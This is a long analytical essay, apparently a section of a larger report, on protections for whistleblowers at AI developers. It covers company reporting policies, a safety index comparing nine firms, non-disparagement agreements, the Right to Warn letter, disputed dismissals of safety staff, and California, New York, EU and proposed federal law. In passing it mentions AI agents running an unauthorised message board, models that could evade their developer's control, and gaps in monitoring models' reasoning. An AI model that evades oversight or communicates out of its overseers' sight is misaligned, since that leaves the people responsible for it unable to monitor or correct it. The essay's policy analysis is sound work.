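Anthropic's published policy is narrower. AIWI, a nonprofit that supports AI whistleblowers, points out that it covers only suspected breaches of the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic handles other misconduct under internal policies. Staff can report anonymously through NAVEX, an external reporting system. Research partners and evaluation organisations seem to be able to use it too. This is useful because an evaluator may see a breach that no employee wants to report.

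The reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who also helps make release decisions and so may receive complaints about them. Anthropic's May 2025 framework dealt with the most obvious case by promising staff a way to report the officer's own conduct to at least one director. In February 2026 the company added more channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation, which many people would find easier than making an accusation.

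An Anthropic engineer who found the same monitoring gap could use this policy if the framework required the monitors. Otherwise, the engineer would have to rely on the internal policy, and outsiders cannot tell what would happen next.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, compares nine companies' arrangements for raising concerns, using evidence from before 4 June. The institute scored each company from 0 to 10 on 29 features of a good policy. It also sent the companies a survey with 16 questions about whistleblowing, but only OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta gave new answers. Google DeepMind said nothing had changed since the previous year, and the Chinese developer Z.ai skipped the questions.

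| Company | What outsiders can read | Average score | A notable gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A policy on breaches of its safety framework | 5.7 | No deadline for acknowledging a report or giving feedback |
| Google DeepMind | Google's general code of conduct | 5.6 | No published whistleblowing policy |
| OpenAI | A full policy | 5.4 | Little explicit protection for reports that the company misled outsiders about risks |
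| Meta | A harassment policy and a code of conduct | 4.7 | No stated safety exception to confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements |
| xAI | A statement that staff can report imminent threats to public safety to government agencies | 1.0 | No provisions specific to AI |
| Alibaba Cloud | A code of ethics that forbids retaliation | 0.5 | No known way to report anonymously |
| Mistral | A statement that a policy exists | 0.5 | No known protection against retaliation |
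| DeepSeek and Z.ai | Nothing | 0.0 | Everything |

The gap at OpenAI is more serious than its place in the table suggests. The institute gave the company 2 out of 10 for protecting people who report that it deceived evaluators, regulators or the public, or suppressed safety results. Anthropic, Google and Meta each scored 10. When an evaluator relies on what a company chooses to share, an employee who knows about a withheld result may be the only person who can correct the record. Deceiving a regulator may be illegal, and OpenAI's general protection for reports of lawbreaking would then apply, but misleading an outside evaluator is often legal.

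None of the nine companies earned a point for monitoring retaliation for a full year after a case, for measuring how well its system works, or for having outsiders certify it. None of them publishes how many reports it receives, either. Companies in other industries do, and the institute cites Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens as examples of openness about their systems. Without such figures, outsiders can't tell whether a hotline gets few reports because staff have few concerns or because they don't trust it.

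Small differences between the top scores mean little. The institute gave zero wherever it found no information, and it sometimes seems to have missed information. OpenAI scored zero for anonymous two-way communication, although its policy describes it. OpenAI scored 10 for giving feedback on time, although it promises this only to people who report misconduct. Google's high score rests largely on its own description of a policy that the public can't read.

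Meta also has such an unpublished policy, and told the institute that it was developing a separate procedure for AI risks. Staff would be able to report anonymously, and all reports would ultimately go to an internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. The recipients would understand a technical complaint but may also be responsible for the decision it concerns. Meta's description does not mention the board.

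### How contracts and equity silence people

A good reporting policy does not help staff who have signed away the right to speak. A confidentiality agreement forbids workers to reveal non-public information. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism, even when it is true and uses only public facts. AI companies need confidentiality agreements for the same reasons as other technology companies, but it is much harder to see why safety would ever require a non-disparagement agreement.

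Equity makes these agreements more powerful. AI companies pay much of their staff's compensation in shares or similar units that vest (are earned) over time. If the company isn't listed on a stock exchange, staff usually can't sell them freely and have to wait for a sale that the company organises. A former employee may therefore hold valuable equity but still depend on the company's goodwill to sell it.

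OpenAI used this dependence until 2024. It asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, and its documents allowed it to cancel the vested equity of those who refused. Some agreements also barred employees from mentioning that the agreement existed. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign, which put nearly $2 million at risk, according to Sayidali and colleagues.

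Vox reported the terms in May. Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he was embarrassed not to have known about the provision. Vox then published company documents that contained such provisions and had his signature on them. OpenAI soon dropped the terms, told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, and released them from their non-disparagement agreements, except where both sides had agreed not to disparage each other. Kokotajlo had not lost his equity, but he could not have counted on keeping it when he refused to sign.

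Altman's statement that OpenAI had never taken back equity may well be true, but it is a weak defence. The threat worked on everyone who signed, and the company had no need to carry it out against people who kept quiet.

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements made staff give up their right to the commission's rewards for tips and get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities. They also objected that the non-disparagement terms had no exception for reporting securities violations. The commission's rules forbid companies to obstruct such reports. OpenAI said that its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms. The commission normally keeps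 complaints confidential, and it does not appear to have announced any action on this one.

In August 2024, Senator Warren and Representative Trahan, both Democrats, asked Altman for details of OpenAI's whistleblower protections so they could judge whether the federal government needed to intervene. They cited a discrepancy between his public comments and reports of what the company had done.

In the institute's 2026 survey, OpenAI said its confidentiality clauses could still limit some public disclosures but did not restrict reports inside the company or to regulators. It said it now used non-disparagement clauses only in particular cases where both sides had agreed to them. In July 2024, Anthropic renounced their use in severance agreements.

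Meta still enforces a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook who wrote a critical memoir. Meta obtained an emergency ruling from an arbitrator, a private judge provided for in the contract. The ruling forbids her to promote the book or disparage the company, and she faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach. Her case is mostly not about AI, but an AI researcher at Meta who signed a similar agreement would have good reason to consider it before speaking out.

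Companies can also discourage criticism without using contracts. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had a growing influence over which AI risk research was considered appropriate to publish. He described a "chilling effect" on people who wanted to publish research on AI risk. Outsiders would find this effect hard to detect, because they wouldn't see papers that were never submitted.

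### The Right to Warn letter

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve others published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the thirteen had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The letter, which VentureBeat printed in full, asked AI companies to accept four principles:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
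2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support a culture of open criticism, in which staff can also raise concerns with the public as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

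The fourth principle is the most controversial because it would let an employee decide that secrecy no longer applies. The signatories accepted that staff should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and, once an adequate anonymous process existed, should use it first. But they didn't say who would decide whether a process was adequate or had failed. A company could reasonably fear that any employee who lost an argument would claim the process had failed.

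Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported that OpenAI responded by saying it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. OpenAI also pointed to its anonymous hotline and its Safety and Security Committee. A hotline to the company's own staff meets only part of the second principle.

By 2026 OpenAI had largely accepted the first principle. Its Integrity Line is anonymous, but Compliance decides whether a safety concern reaches the board. On the third principle, staff may approach regulators but not the public. OpenAI has not adopted the fourth, and its main policy makes no exception for an employee who goes public after every other channel has failed.

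The signatories also complained that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them involved legal conduct. Later legislation addresses part of that problem, but a legal protection helps only if a worker can show that the employer retaliated.

In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a senior safety executive, within weeks of her objecting to a planned erotica feature in ChatGPT and raising concerns about children's safety. The company said that her objections played no part in the dismissal and that she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies. As Sayidali and colleagues write, almost nobody in her position can prove retaliation. It is equally hard for an employer to prove that it would have dismissed a critic anyway.

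### The October 2026 dismissals

OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff around 1 October 2026. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. Mikita Balesni had also worked on the investigation, and on an effort to get several companies to keep their models' reasoning readable. Jasmine Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases.

OpenAI first said that an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information and a pattern of misconduct (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). On 9 October it called the matter a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company has not publicly explained what each person did. It did not link the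 dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

The three gave their side in an open letter on 8 October and in separate posts.

Korbak said that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him because of how he had communicated with METR. He got this explanation only verbally, and a guard then walked him out. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. According to the letter, OpenAI was still writing its rules for this kind of investigation while the investigation was under way, and he tried to follow the rules as they stood.

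Balesni said the company told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. His work on an agreement between companies could not succeed unless he talked to outsiders. According to the letter, he discussed the work with directors and senior executives, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.

Wang said the stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She had received access to the account for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department did not. The executive's messages appeared in her own inbox, and she opened a sensitive one by accident. She said she told the executive within minutes.

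Korbak and colleagues also denied giving The Information the material for an article about models that would be harder to monitor. They said the article had damaged their efforts to limit such models. They had heard rumours about a memo to the board, but OpenAI had never raised it with them, so they had no chance to answer.

If Wang's account is complete, dismissal was a very harsh response to an accident she reported herself. It may not be complete, because OpenAI has logs and messages the public has not seen. The public does not know which rules the company thinks the three broke, what information they allegedly shared or with whom, or whether it had the same complaint about all three. OpenAI may owe its former employees some privacy, but it could state which policy applied without revealing secrets.

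OpenAI could really have dismissed Korbak and Balesni because it thought they shared too much, and they could really have believed that their jobs required it. In that case the company would not have been punishing dissent, but its staff would still learn that they can lose their jobs for working closely with an evaluator. OpenAI's policy against retaliation may not protect them, because it covers people who raise concerns or help with investigations of reports, and an employee who answers an evaluator's questions as part of their normal work may be doing neither.

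OpenAI had a similar dispute in 2024. In *OpenAI #8*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) quotes the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who said that HR officially warned him for sending the board a memo about the risk of Chinese espionage. OpenAI later dismissed him for leaking. He said the leak was a document about future safety measures, which he had checked for sensitive material and sent to three outside researchers for comments. The company said that his raising concerns had not led to his dismissal. In both years, the employee and the company disagreed about where useful consultation ended and leaking began, and the company's view prevailed.

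The timing of the 2026 dismissals drew more criticism than the details. Two days earlier, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had signed a White House accord in which companies agreed to work with independent auditors or evaluators. In the opinion article *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch and two co-authors (2026) argued that OpenAI had promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for doing so. All three help AI whistleblowers and take the employees' side on disputed facts, but they are right that OpenAI had offered no further evidence by 12 October.

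The three had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to stop working with METR, but OpenAI included METR in the embedded assessments of November. They had also asked for clear rules on how staff may work with outsiders. OpenAI's list of employees who may talk freely to Apollo Research is clear. But although it protects those employees from ending up in Korbak's position, it makes speaking riskier for everyone else.

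Some workers avoid these channels. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned publicly that AI could become too powerful for humans to control. According to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026), he was due to testify on 5 October at the request of the New York City Council's speaker, who had urged AI whistleblowers to come forward. Someone who has resigned can't be dismissed, but loses access to new evidence and usually remains bound by confidentiality.

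Others raise concerns as a group. In July, about a thousand workers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies petitioned the US government for regulation (Washenko, 2026, *AI company employees petition US government for regulation*). No company could easily dismiss so many people. A petition works well for expressing a general opinion, but poorly for reporting that a particular model failed a particular test.

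### Protecting secrets without silencing staff

Secrecy keeps research plans from competitors, but it can also prevent serious harm. Someone who stole a model's weights could remove its safeguards. Test records may explain how to build a weapon or break into a computer system, and releasing those would be dangerous no matter who did it or why. A leak can also harm safety work directly, as Korbak and colleagues said of the article in The Information.

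These reasons apply to much less information than companies usually keep confidential. An employee can report that a model went on sale before its last safety test ended without describing the model or the test. Revealing that a director never received a warning would not help anyone build a weapon. Reports about procedure are often safe to share widely, but a report about a dangerous capability may need to go to someone who can keep it secret.

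An independent hotline mainly protects the worker's identity. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all use reporting systems run by outside firms, so the company does not automatically learn who filed a report. However, a detailed complaint about a project with five members may still reveal its author. The outside firm usually passes the report back to the company without judging it.

Workers can sometimes get an independent judgment without revealing confidential information. AIWI runs Third Opinion, a service that lets people at AI companies anonymously ask outside experts general questions. The engineer in the earlier example might ask how serious it is to run a cybersecurity test without monitoring a model's reasoning, without naming the company or the model. The engineer could learn that the worry was misplaced, which would avoid a dispute, or gain the confidence to pursue it. The experts can't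 establish what happened inside the company.

That requires somebody to see the confidential evidence. One solution is to name recipients in advance who are allowed to receive secrets, have the expertise to understand them and can store them securely. They might work for a government agency or for the "appropriate independent organization" that the Right to Warn signatories had in mind. OpenAI already allows Transluce to take concerns directly to the Safety and Security Committee. Giving employees the same right would be a modest change and would expose no secrets outside the company.

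American intelligence agencies have used a system of cleared recipients since 1998. An employee with an urgent concern can take it to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it appears credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to send a credible complaint to the intelligence committees of Congress, whose members may see classified material. The employee can therefore report a secret programme without making it public.

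This system failed at first in 2019, when the acting director of national intelligence withheld a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine. The inspector general had judged it credible and urgent, but the director consulted the Justice Department and let the seven-day deadline pass. Congress learned of the complaint because the inspector general told the committees that it existed, without describing its contents. Anyone who receives secret reports about AI would need at least the power to tell Congress that a report exists, so that a company or an official could not suppress a warning by refusing to pass it on.

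## Which laws protect AI whistleblowers

A company can promise not to punish staff who raise concerns, but workers need a way to enforce that promise. Whistleblower laws provide one by letting them sue the employer or complain to a government agency. Most American whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, which leaves a gap for AI because a developer can create a serious danger without breaking any law.

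### What a whistleblower law contains

These laws mostly operate after the event. A worker reports a problem, the employer dismisses or demotes the worker, and the worker brings a claim for retaliation. The claim's chances depend on six features of the law:

- Who can report. Some laws cover only employees, while others include contractors, former staff and job applicants.
- What they can report. Nearly all laws cover breaches of the law. Fewer cover dangers to the public that break no law.
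- What they must believe. A worker who turns out to be wrong usually keeps the protection if the belief was reasonable. A "good faith" test is easier to meet, because it requires only an honest belief.
- Whom they can tell. Regulators and managers usually count, but journalists rarely do.
- What they can win. Remedies include getting the job back, lost pay, damages and legal costs.
- Who has to prove what. Employers seldom admit to retaliation, so this often decides the case.

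A report is a protected disclosure if the law covers the person making it, the recipient and the subject, and if that person holds the belief the law requires.

Suppose a company dismisses an engineer six weeks after a safety report and cites poor performance. Ordinarily, the engineer must prove that the report was the real reason. Under stronger laws, the engineer need only show that the report was a "contributing factor" in the dismissal. The employer must then prove by "clear and convincing" evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have dismissed the engineer anyway. This helps the engineer when both explanations are plausible, which is often the case when a critic loses a job.

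### The gap in American law

The United States has no general law protecting private-sector workers who report dangers to the public. Luskin points out in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that Congress has instead acted one industry at a time. It protected workers in nuclear power in 1978, airlines in 2000 and finance in 2010, but has passed nothing similar for AI.

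The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects staff of listed companies who report securities fraud and related offences. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 protects people who report securities violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission. It entitles them to double back pay if their employer retaliates, and sometimes to a share of the money the commission collects. The commission's Rule 21F-17 prohibits obstructing such reports, including through confidentiality agreements.

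These acts can help an AI worker if the company has misled investors about a danger. Sarbanes-Oxley already protects staff at Google and Meta, and it would also protect Anthropic's staff after the company's planned stock listing. But the worker has to report the deception, because a company that accurately described a dangerous model to its investors might not have violated any securities law.

The history of Sarbanes-Oxley also shows that a narrow definition of who can report can leave many workers unprotected. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) recount in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the Labor Department's narrow readings led to the dismissal of more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases. Many failed because the worker's employer was a private subsidiary of the listed company. Congress extended Sarbanes-Oxley to subsidiaries in 2010, and the Supreme Court later held that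 it also covers employees of a listed company's contractors.

California's general whistleblower law, which applies to every industry, protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law to a government agency, their manager or a colleague who can investigate. It does not cover contractors or reports of dangers that are legal. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, describes both gaps as significant for AI, because developers often use contractors for safety testing and new risks often break no law. The Right to Warn signatories also complained about the second gap in 2024. If they had told the state that a model was too dangerous to release, the general law would not have protected them, because no law limited how dangerous a model could be.

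### California's SB 53

SB 53 partly filled this gap on 1 January 2026. Its whistleblower section, which FindLaw reproduces, forbids frontier developers from retaliating against a "covered employee" who reports certain dangers or a breach of the act's rules on frontier AI. It also forbids them from using a contract or policy to prevent such a report.

Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Those incidents include a model causing death after its developer loses control of it, and harm from the theft of a model's weights. LawAI thinks that most employees whose work relates to AI safety probably qualify. A broad reading would also cover the staff who guard the weights against theft, while a narrow one might cover only the few people who work on catastrophic risks. The courts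 may have to decide, so some employees may not know whether they are covered before they make a report.

**The danger test.** A covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe that what the developer is doing creates a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, and that the danger comes from a catastrophic risk. For a risk to count as catastrophic, it must be foreseeable and material, and it must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also contribute to the harm in one of three ways:

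1. It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
2. It carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight.
3. It evades the control of its developer or user.

This excludes some very serious harms. As LawAI notes, a cyberattack that a person directs a model to carry out does not qualify, however large it is. Neither does a model that might kill hundreds of people in separate incidents. The threshold is also hard to apply to a risk that nobody can measure well. An OpenAI employee who saw the agents' unauthorised message board in May 2026 might have found it alarming, but would have had to decide whether it pointed to a material risk of a billion-dollar loss. Reasonable cause to believe it did would have been enough, even if the employee turned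 out to be wrong, but a cautious person might well have kept quiet.

**Who can receive a report.** A covered employee can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The act does not define "federal authority", and LawAI doubts that the term necessarily includes members of Congress. Journalists and outside evaluators are not on the list. The act bans only agreements that prevent reports to the recipients it names, although the whistleblower lawyers Alexis Ronickher and Isabel Rothberg write in *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) that it bans agreements that stop employees from speaking publicly.

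The attorney general also runs a telephone hotline for whistleblowers and refers calls to the appropriate agency. Officials must keep the caller's identity and the employer's name confidential during their initial review, according to a summary by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. It is less clear what happens to that information afterwards. LawAI's criticism that the state's outside channels have no confidentiality requirement therefore seems overstated for the hotline.

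Large frontier developers must also provide a "reasonable internal process" for covered employees to report anonymously. Every month, the developer must update the employee who made the report on its investigation and what it has done in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses of wrongdoing.

These duties go further than OpenAI's published policy on safety concerns, which sets no deadline for a reply and lets the Compliance team decide whether the board hears about a concern. Under SB 53, the directors must hear about every qualifying report. But only weeks passed between OpenAI's staff noticing suspicious activity and the Hugging Face break-in, so a quarterly briefing could easily have come too late for the directors to act.

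Employees can use the channel if they believe in good faith that there is a danger, but the ban on retaliation protects them only if they have reasonable cause for that belief. Someone with an honest but poorly supported worry could therefore use the channel properly, be identified, face retaliation and have no claim under this section. LawAI also points out that the act does not explicitly stop a company from trying to identify an anonymous reporter. If a company opened the channel only to a small safety team, few people could have made the report.

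Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. The employee can also ask a court to order the company to stop the retaliation while the case continues. When deciding whether to grant the order, the court must consider the "chilling effect" on other employees, and an appeal does not suspend the order. An employee who wins can recover legal fees.

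SB 53 is less clear about whether the employee can recover lost pay. Ronickher and Rothberg object that it does not explicitly authorise compensation for economic harm or emotional distress, though other California laws do. LawAI assumes that a whistleblower who sues could win damages. Either reading is possible, because the whistleblower section does not mention damages but preserves remedies under other state laws. The state can fine an employer up to $10,000 for each act of retaliation, which is negligible for a developer with at least $500 million in revenue. Other violations of SB 53 carry fines of up to $1 million.

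**Reports of lawbreaking.** SB 53 also helps employees outside the safety team, because the general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a violation of the act. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks and forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a company skips a test it promised in its framework, an engineer in any department can report that as lawbreaking. LawAI considers this protection a major success of the act. The protection also partly fills the gap in OpenAI's own policy on reports that the company misled outsiders.

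This route depends on how specific the company's promises are, because a vague framework gives staff fewer breaches to report. It also depends on whether the employer meets the act's computing-power threshold, which outsiders often cannot tell. In January 2026, LawAI listed only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one. The list is probably longer now.

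From 2027, California's attorney general will publish an anonymised summary of employees' reports each year, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* (2025). The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) exempts the reports themselves from public records requests, which protects the people who made them. The summary should at least show whether anybody is using the law.

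### How late amendments narrowed SB 53

The restriction to safety staff was added late. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted in an analysis that the amendments had gone into print late the previous week and that some groups might not have had time to update their positions. Anthropic supported the bill. Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it, and the state's chamber of commerce opposed it unless amended.

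The public still does not know who asked for the changes. According to the San Francisco Public Press, the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, said just after it passed that he could not recall details of the final days. When the newspaper asked for the names of those involved, a spokesperson said they were "unable to answer these questions". Letters in the legislature's files show that opponents had objected strongly to the early whistleblower provisions. Industry pressure is therefore a likely explanation, but the letters do not show which company or group obtained the change.

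The narrower rule has a reasonable defence, although Wiener's office did not offer it. LawAI suggests that people responsible for handling serious incidents are often best placed to judge a risk, so their reports should be better informed. Another critic, Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, credits the act with protecting internal reports and requiring companies to tell staff about their rights.

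The law lets every employee report a broken safety promise, so "illusion" is too strong a word for it. But the criticism is right about dangers that break no law. A software engineer may discover by accident that a model can escape its controls, and that evidence is just as good whatever the engineer's job description. Requiring reasonable belief already discourages uninformed reports, so restricting protection by job role adds little except uncertainty.

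### New York's older and broader law

New York's RAISE Act will not add any whistleblower protections when it takes effect in January. An earlier version of the bill included some, which Whistleblower Network News described in *New York’s Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers*. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has no whistleblower section but preserves workers' rights under other laws.

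New York's general whistleblower law is broader than California's. The New York State Senate's *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*, section 740 of the state's labour law, protects employees in any industry who reasonably believe that an employer's conduct poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". They do not have to identify a broken law or a risk to more than 50 people. LawAI notes that significant harm to a single person can be enough. The law also covers former employees and self-employed contractors, and it applies whether or not the report was part of the person's job.

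A worker can report to a supervisor or to a "public body", which includes regulators, police, courts, Congress and state legislatures. Before going to a public body, the worker must normally make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and give the employer a reasonable chance to correct the problem. Exceptions include when the danger is imminent and serious, when the worker reasonably fears that the company would destroy evidence, and when a supervisor already knows and will not act.

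Workers have two years to sue. A court can order reinstatement, lost pay, a civil penalty of up to $10,000 and, for wilful or malicious retaliation, punitive damages. Threatening to report someone to the immigration authorities also counts as retaliation, which matters because the industry employs many foreign researchers. The main weakness is that section 740 does not require clear and convincing evidence from an employer that defends itself by showing it acted for other reasons. A court can also order a worker who brings a baseless case to pay the employer's legal costs.

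In September 2026 New York Attorney General Letitia James urged AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through her office's online portal, which accepts anonymous complaints. She did not name a company or announce an investigation, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). Her office can bring cases over data security, fraud and hacking, and from January it can also bring them under the RAISE Act. In November she set up an AI enforcement unit, according to Compliance Week's *New York AG launches AI enforcement unit as states crack down* (2026), so someone with relevant expertise may read the complaints.

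James's invitation did not change the law on retaliation. Unless an exception applied, a worker who used the portal without first telling a supervisor could lose section 740's protection if the employer discovered who made the report. Anonymity therefore matters more than it would if reports to the attorney general were automatically protected.

The RAISE Act will require a new office in the Department of Financial Services to create an official channel for the public to report critical safety incidents, and an employee could presumably use it. The office must review reports from developers, but it may choose whether to review those from the public.

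### The European Union's directive and reporting tool

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 requires member states to protect people who report breaches of EU law in listed areas. The AI Act extended the directive to cover reports of breaches of the act, starting on 2 August 2026. Member states implement the directive through national laws, so the details differ between countries.

The directive covers a much wider group than SB 53: employees, self-employed workers, job applicants, former staff, shareholders, and people who work for a company's contractors and suppliers. It also protects a whistleblower's colleagues and relatives who might suffer because of the report. LawAI thinks that SB 53's lack of protection for family members could strongly discourage reports in the San Francisco area, where couples often both work in AI.

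To be protected, a person needs reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true, and can report it inside the company or go straight to an authority. Companies with at least 50 workers must generally have an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. If the employer then punishes the person, a court must presume that it was retaliation unless the employer proves otherwise. Unlike in California, the worker does not have to show that the report contributed to the punishment. A person who goes public can also be protected, under the same conditions as in OpenAI's European supplement.

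In November 2025 the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, opened an online tool for reporting breaches of the act. People can report anonymously in any official EU language, and officials can send them follow-up questions without learning who they are. Gitau and colleagues, two of whom advised the office on the channel, describe it as the world's first to specialise in AI. Someone in California could use the tool, but the directive would probably not protect them from dismissal by an American employer.

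The directive does not directly protect people who report dangers that break no law. But its definition of a breach includes conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule, and the AI Act requires providers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Neglecting a danger would therefore often count as a breach. The definition would be harder to apply if the company had carefully assessed the danger and accepted it, and nobody yet knows how courts will handle such a case.

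### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

A federal law would avoid some of these differences between places. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S. 1792 in the Senate and H.R. 3460 in the House) would apply to employers across the country, with no minimum revenue or computing power. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors.

The bill before the U.S. Congress would protect reports on two subjects. An "AI security vulnerability" is a security failure that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI. An "AI violation" is a breach of federal law connected with AI, or a failure to "appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. Including failures to respond would fill much of the gap in protection for people who report dangers that break no law. Whistleblowers would need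 a reasonable belief, not proof, and could report to a regulator, the U.S. attorney general, Congress, a supervisor or a colleague with power to act.

A worker who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department. If the department had not issued a final decision within 180 days, the worker could sue in federal court and have a jury decide the case. A worker who won would get their job back with the same seniority, twice the lost pay with interest, and compensation including legal costs. No contract could waive these rights, and an employer could not force the dispute into private arbitration first.

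The bill takes its procedure and burden of proof from the airline whistleblower law of 2000. The worker must show that the report contributed to the employer's decision to retaliate, and the employer must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. The bill also seems to adopt the airline law's deadline, which gives workers only 90 days to complain to the Labor Department. The bill's own time limits of several years apply to lawsuits, which a worker can bring only after complaining to the department. A dismissed researcher who spent four months looking for a lawyer might therefore miss the deadline.

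The Senate referred the bill to its health, education and labour committee in May 2025, according to U.S. Congress records, and Congress has not passed it. Sayidali and colleagues were still pressing lawmakers to strengthen it in August 2026. The delay leaves workers dependent on state laws. President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that aims to block state regulation of AI, though such an order cannot repeal a state law.

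The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment (CARMA), a think tank, proposed amendments to the bill in July 2026. In their analysis, Gitau and colleagues support the bill but find several gaps.

They object first to the phrase "failure to appropriately respond". They argue that a whistleblower would have to show both a danger and an inadequate response, and that a company could cite almost any response in its defence. They would protect workers for reporting the danger, without also requiring an inadequate response, as the law for federal employees does. The double burden is lighter than they suggest, because the worker would need only a reasonable belief that the response was inadequate. But the phrase is a problem for someone who reports a danger on the day they discover it, before the company has had time to respond, and deleting it would solve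 that.

The bill also leaves out many outside evaluators. It protects a self-employed tester whom the developer pays, but not an employee of an evaluation organisation, who has no employment relationship with the developer. Gitau and colleagues would protect anyone with access to a non-public AI system or safety information under a written agreement. Congress has similarly protected employees of federal contractors and subcontractors who report wrongdoing. The case for protecting evaluators is strong because they may be the first to notice that a company has left a bad result out of its report.

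The bill would double a worker's lost "back pay", but courts have not settled whether that includes shares the worker had not yet earned. One court recently held that stock options are not wages. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put engineers' median pay at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity. If back pay excluded equity, a senior researcher might recover double the salary and still lose most of the money at stake. The amendment would name equity explicitly.

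The proposal would also make these changes:

- Protect reports that a company broke a state AI law, such as SB 53, and add state regulators to the list of recipients.
- Presume retaliation if the employer punishes a worker within 90 days of a report, unless the employer can prove otherwise. California introduced such a rule with SB 497, but SB 53's whistleblower section does not contain one.
- Forbid confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements that could discourage a protected report, following the securities commission's rule. The bill already makes such agreements unenforceable against a whistleblower, but a worker who doesn't know that may stay silent.
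- Treat the withdrawal of a work visa as retaliation, and let the worker stay in the country while the case continues.
- Let a court restore someone's job while the case continues. The airline procedure already allows a preliminary reinstatement order, but only after the Labor Department has investigated.
- Fine companies up to 1% of worldwide annual revenue for each violation, and make deliberate retaliation by individual managers a crime.

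The most controversial amendment would protect people who go public if official channels had failed or would be futile, or if the danger was imminent and serious. It would exclude classified information. Gitau and colleagues acknowledge that American law has no precedent for protecting employees who go directly to the public, though other jurisdictions do protect them. They argue that a company could then avoid some burdensome regulation, because staff would be free to raise the alarm. The amendment has the same problem as the Right to Warn letter, because the worker initially decides whether the other channels have failed. A court could review that decision later, but it could not make published details of a dangerous capability secret again. Limiting the technical detail a person may publish would make the amendment safer.

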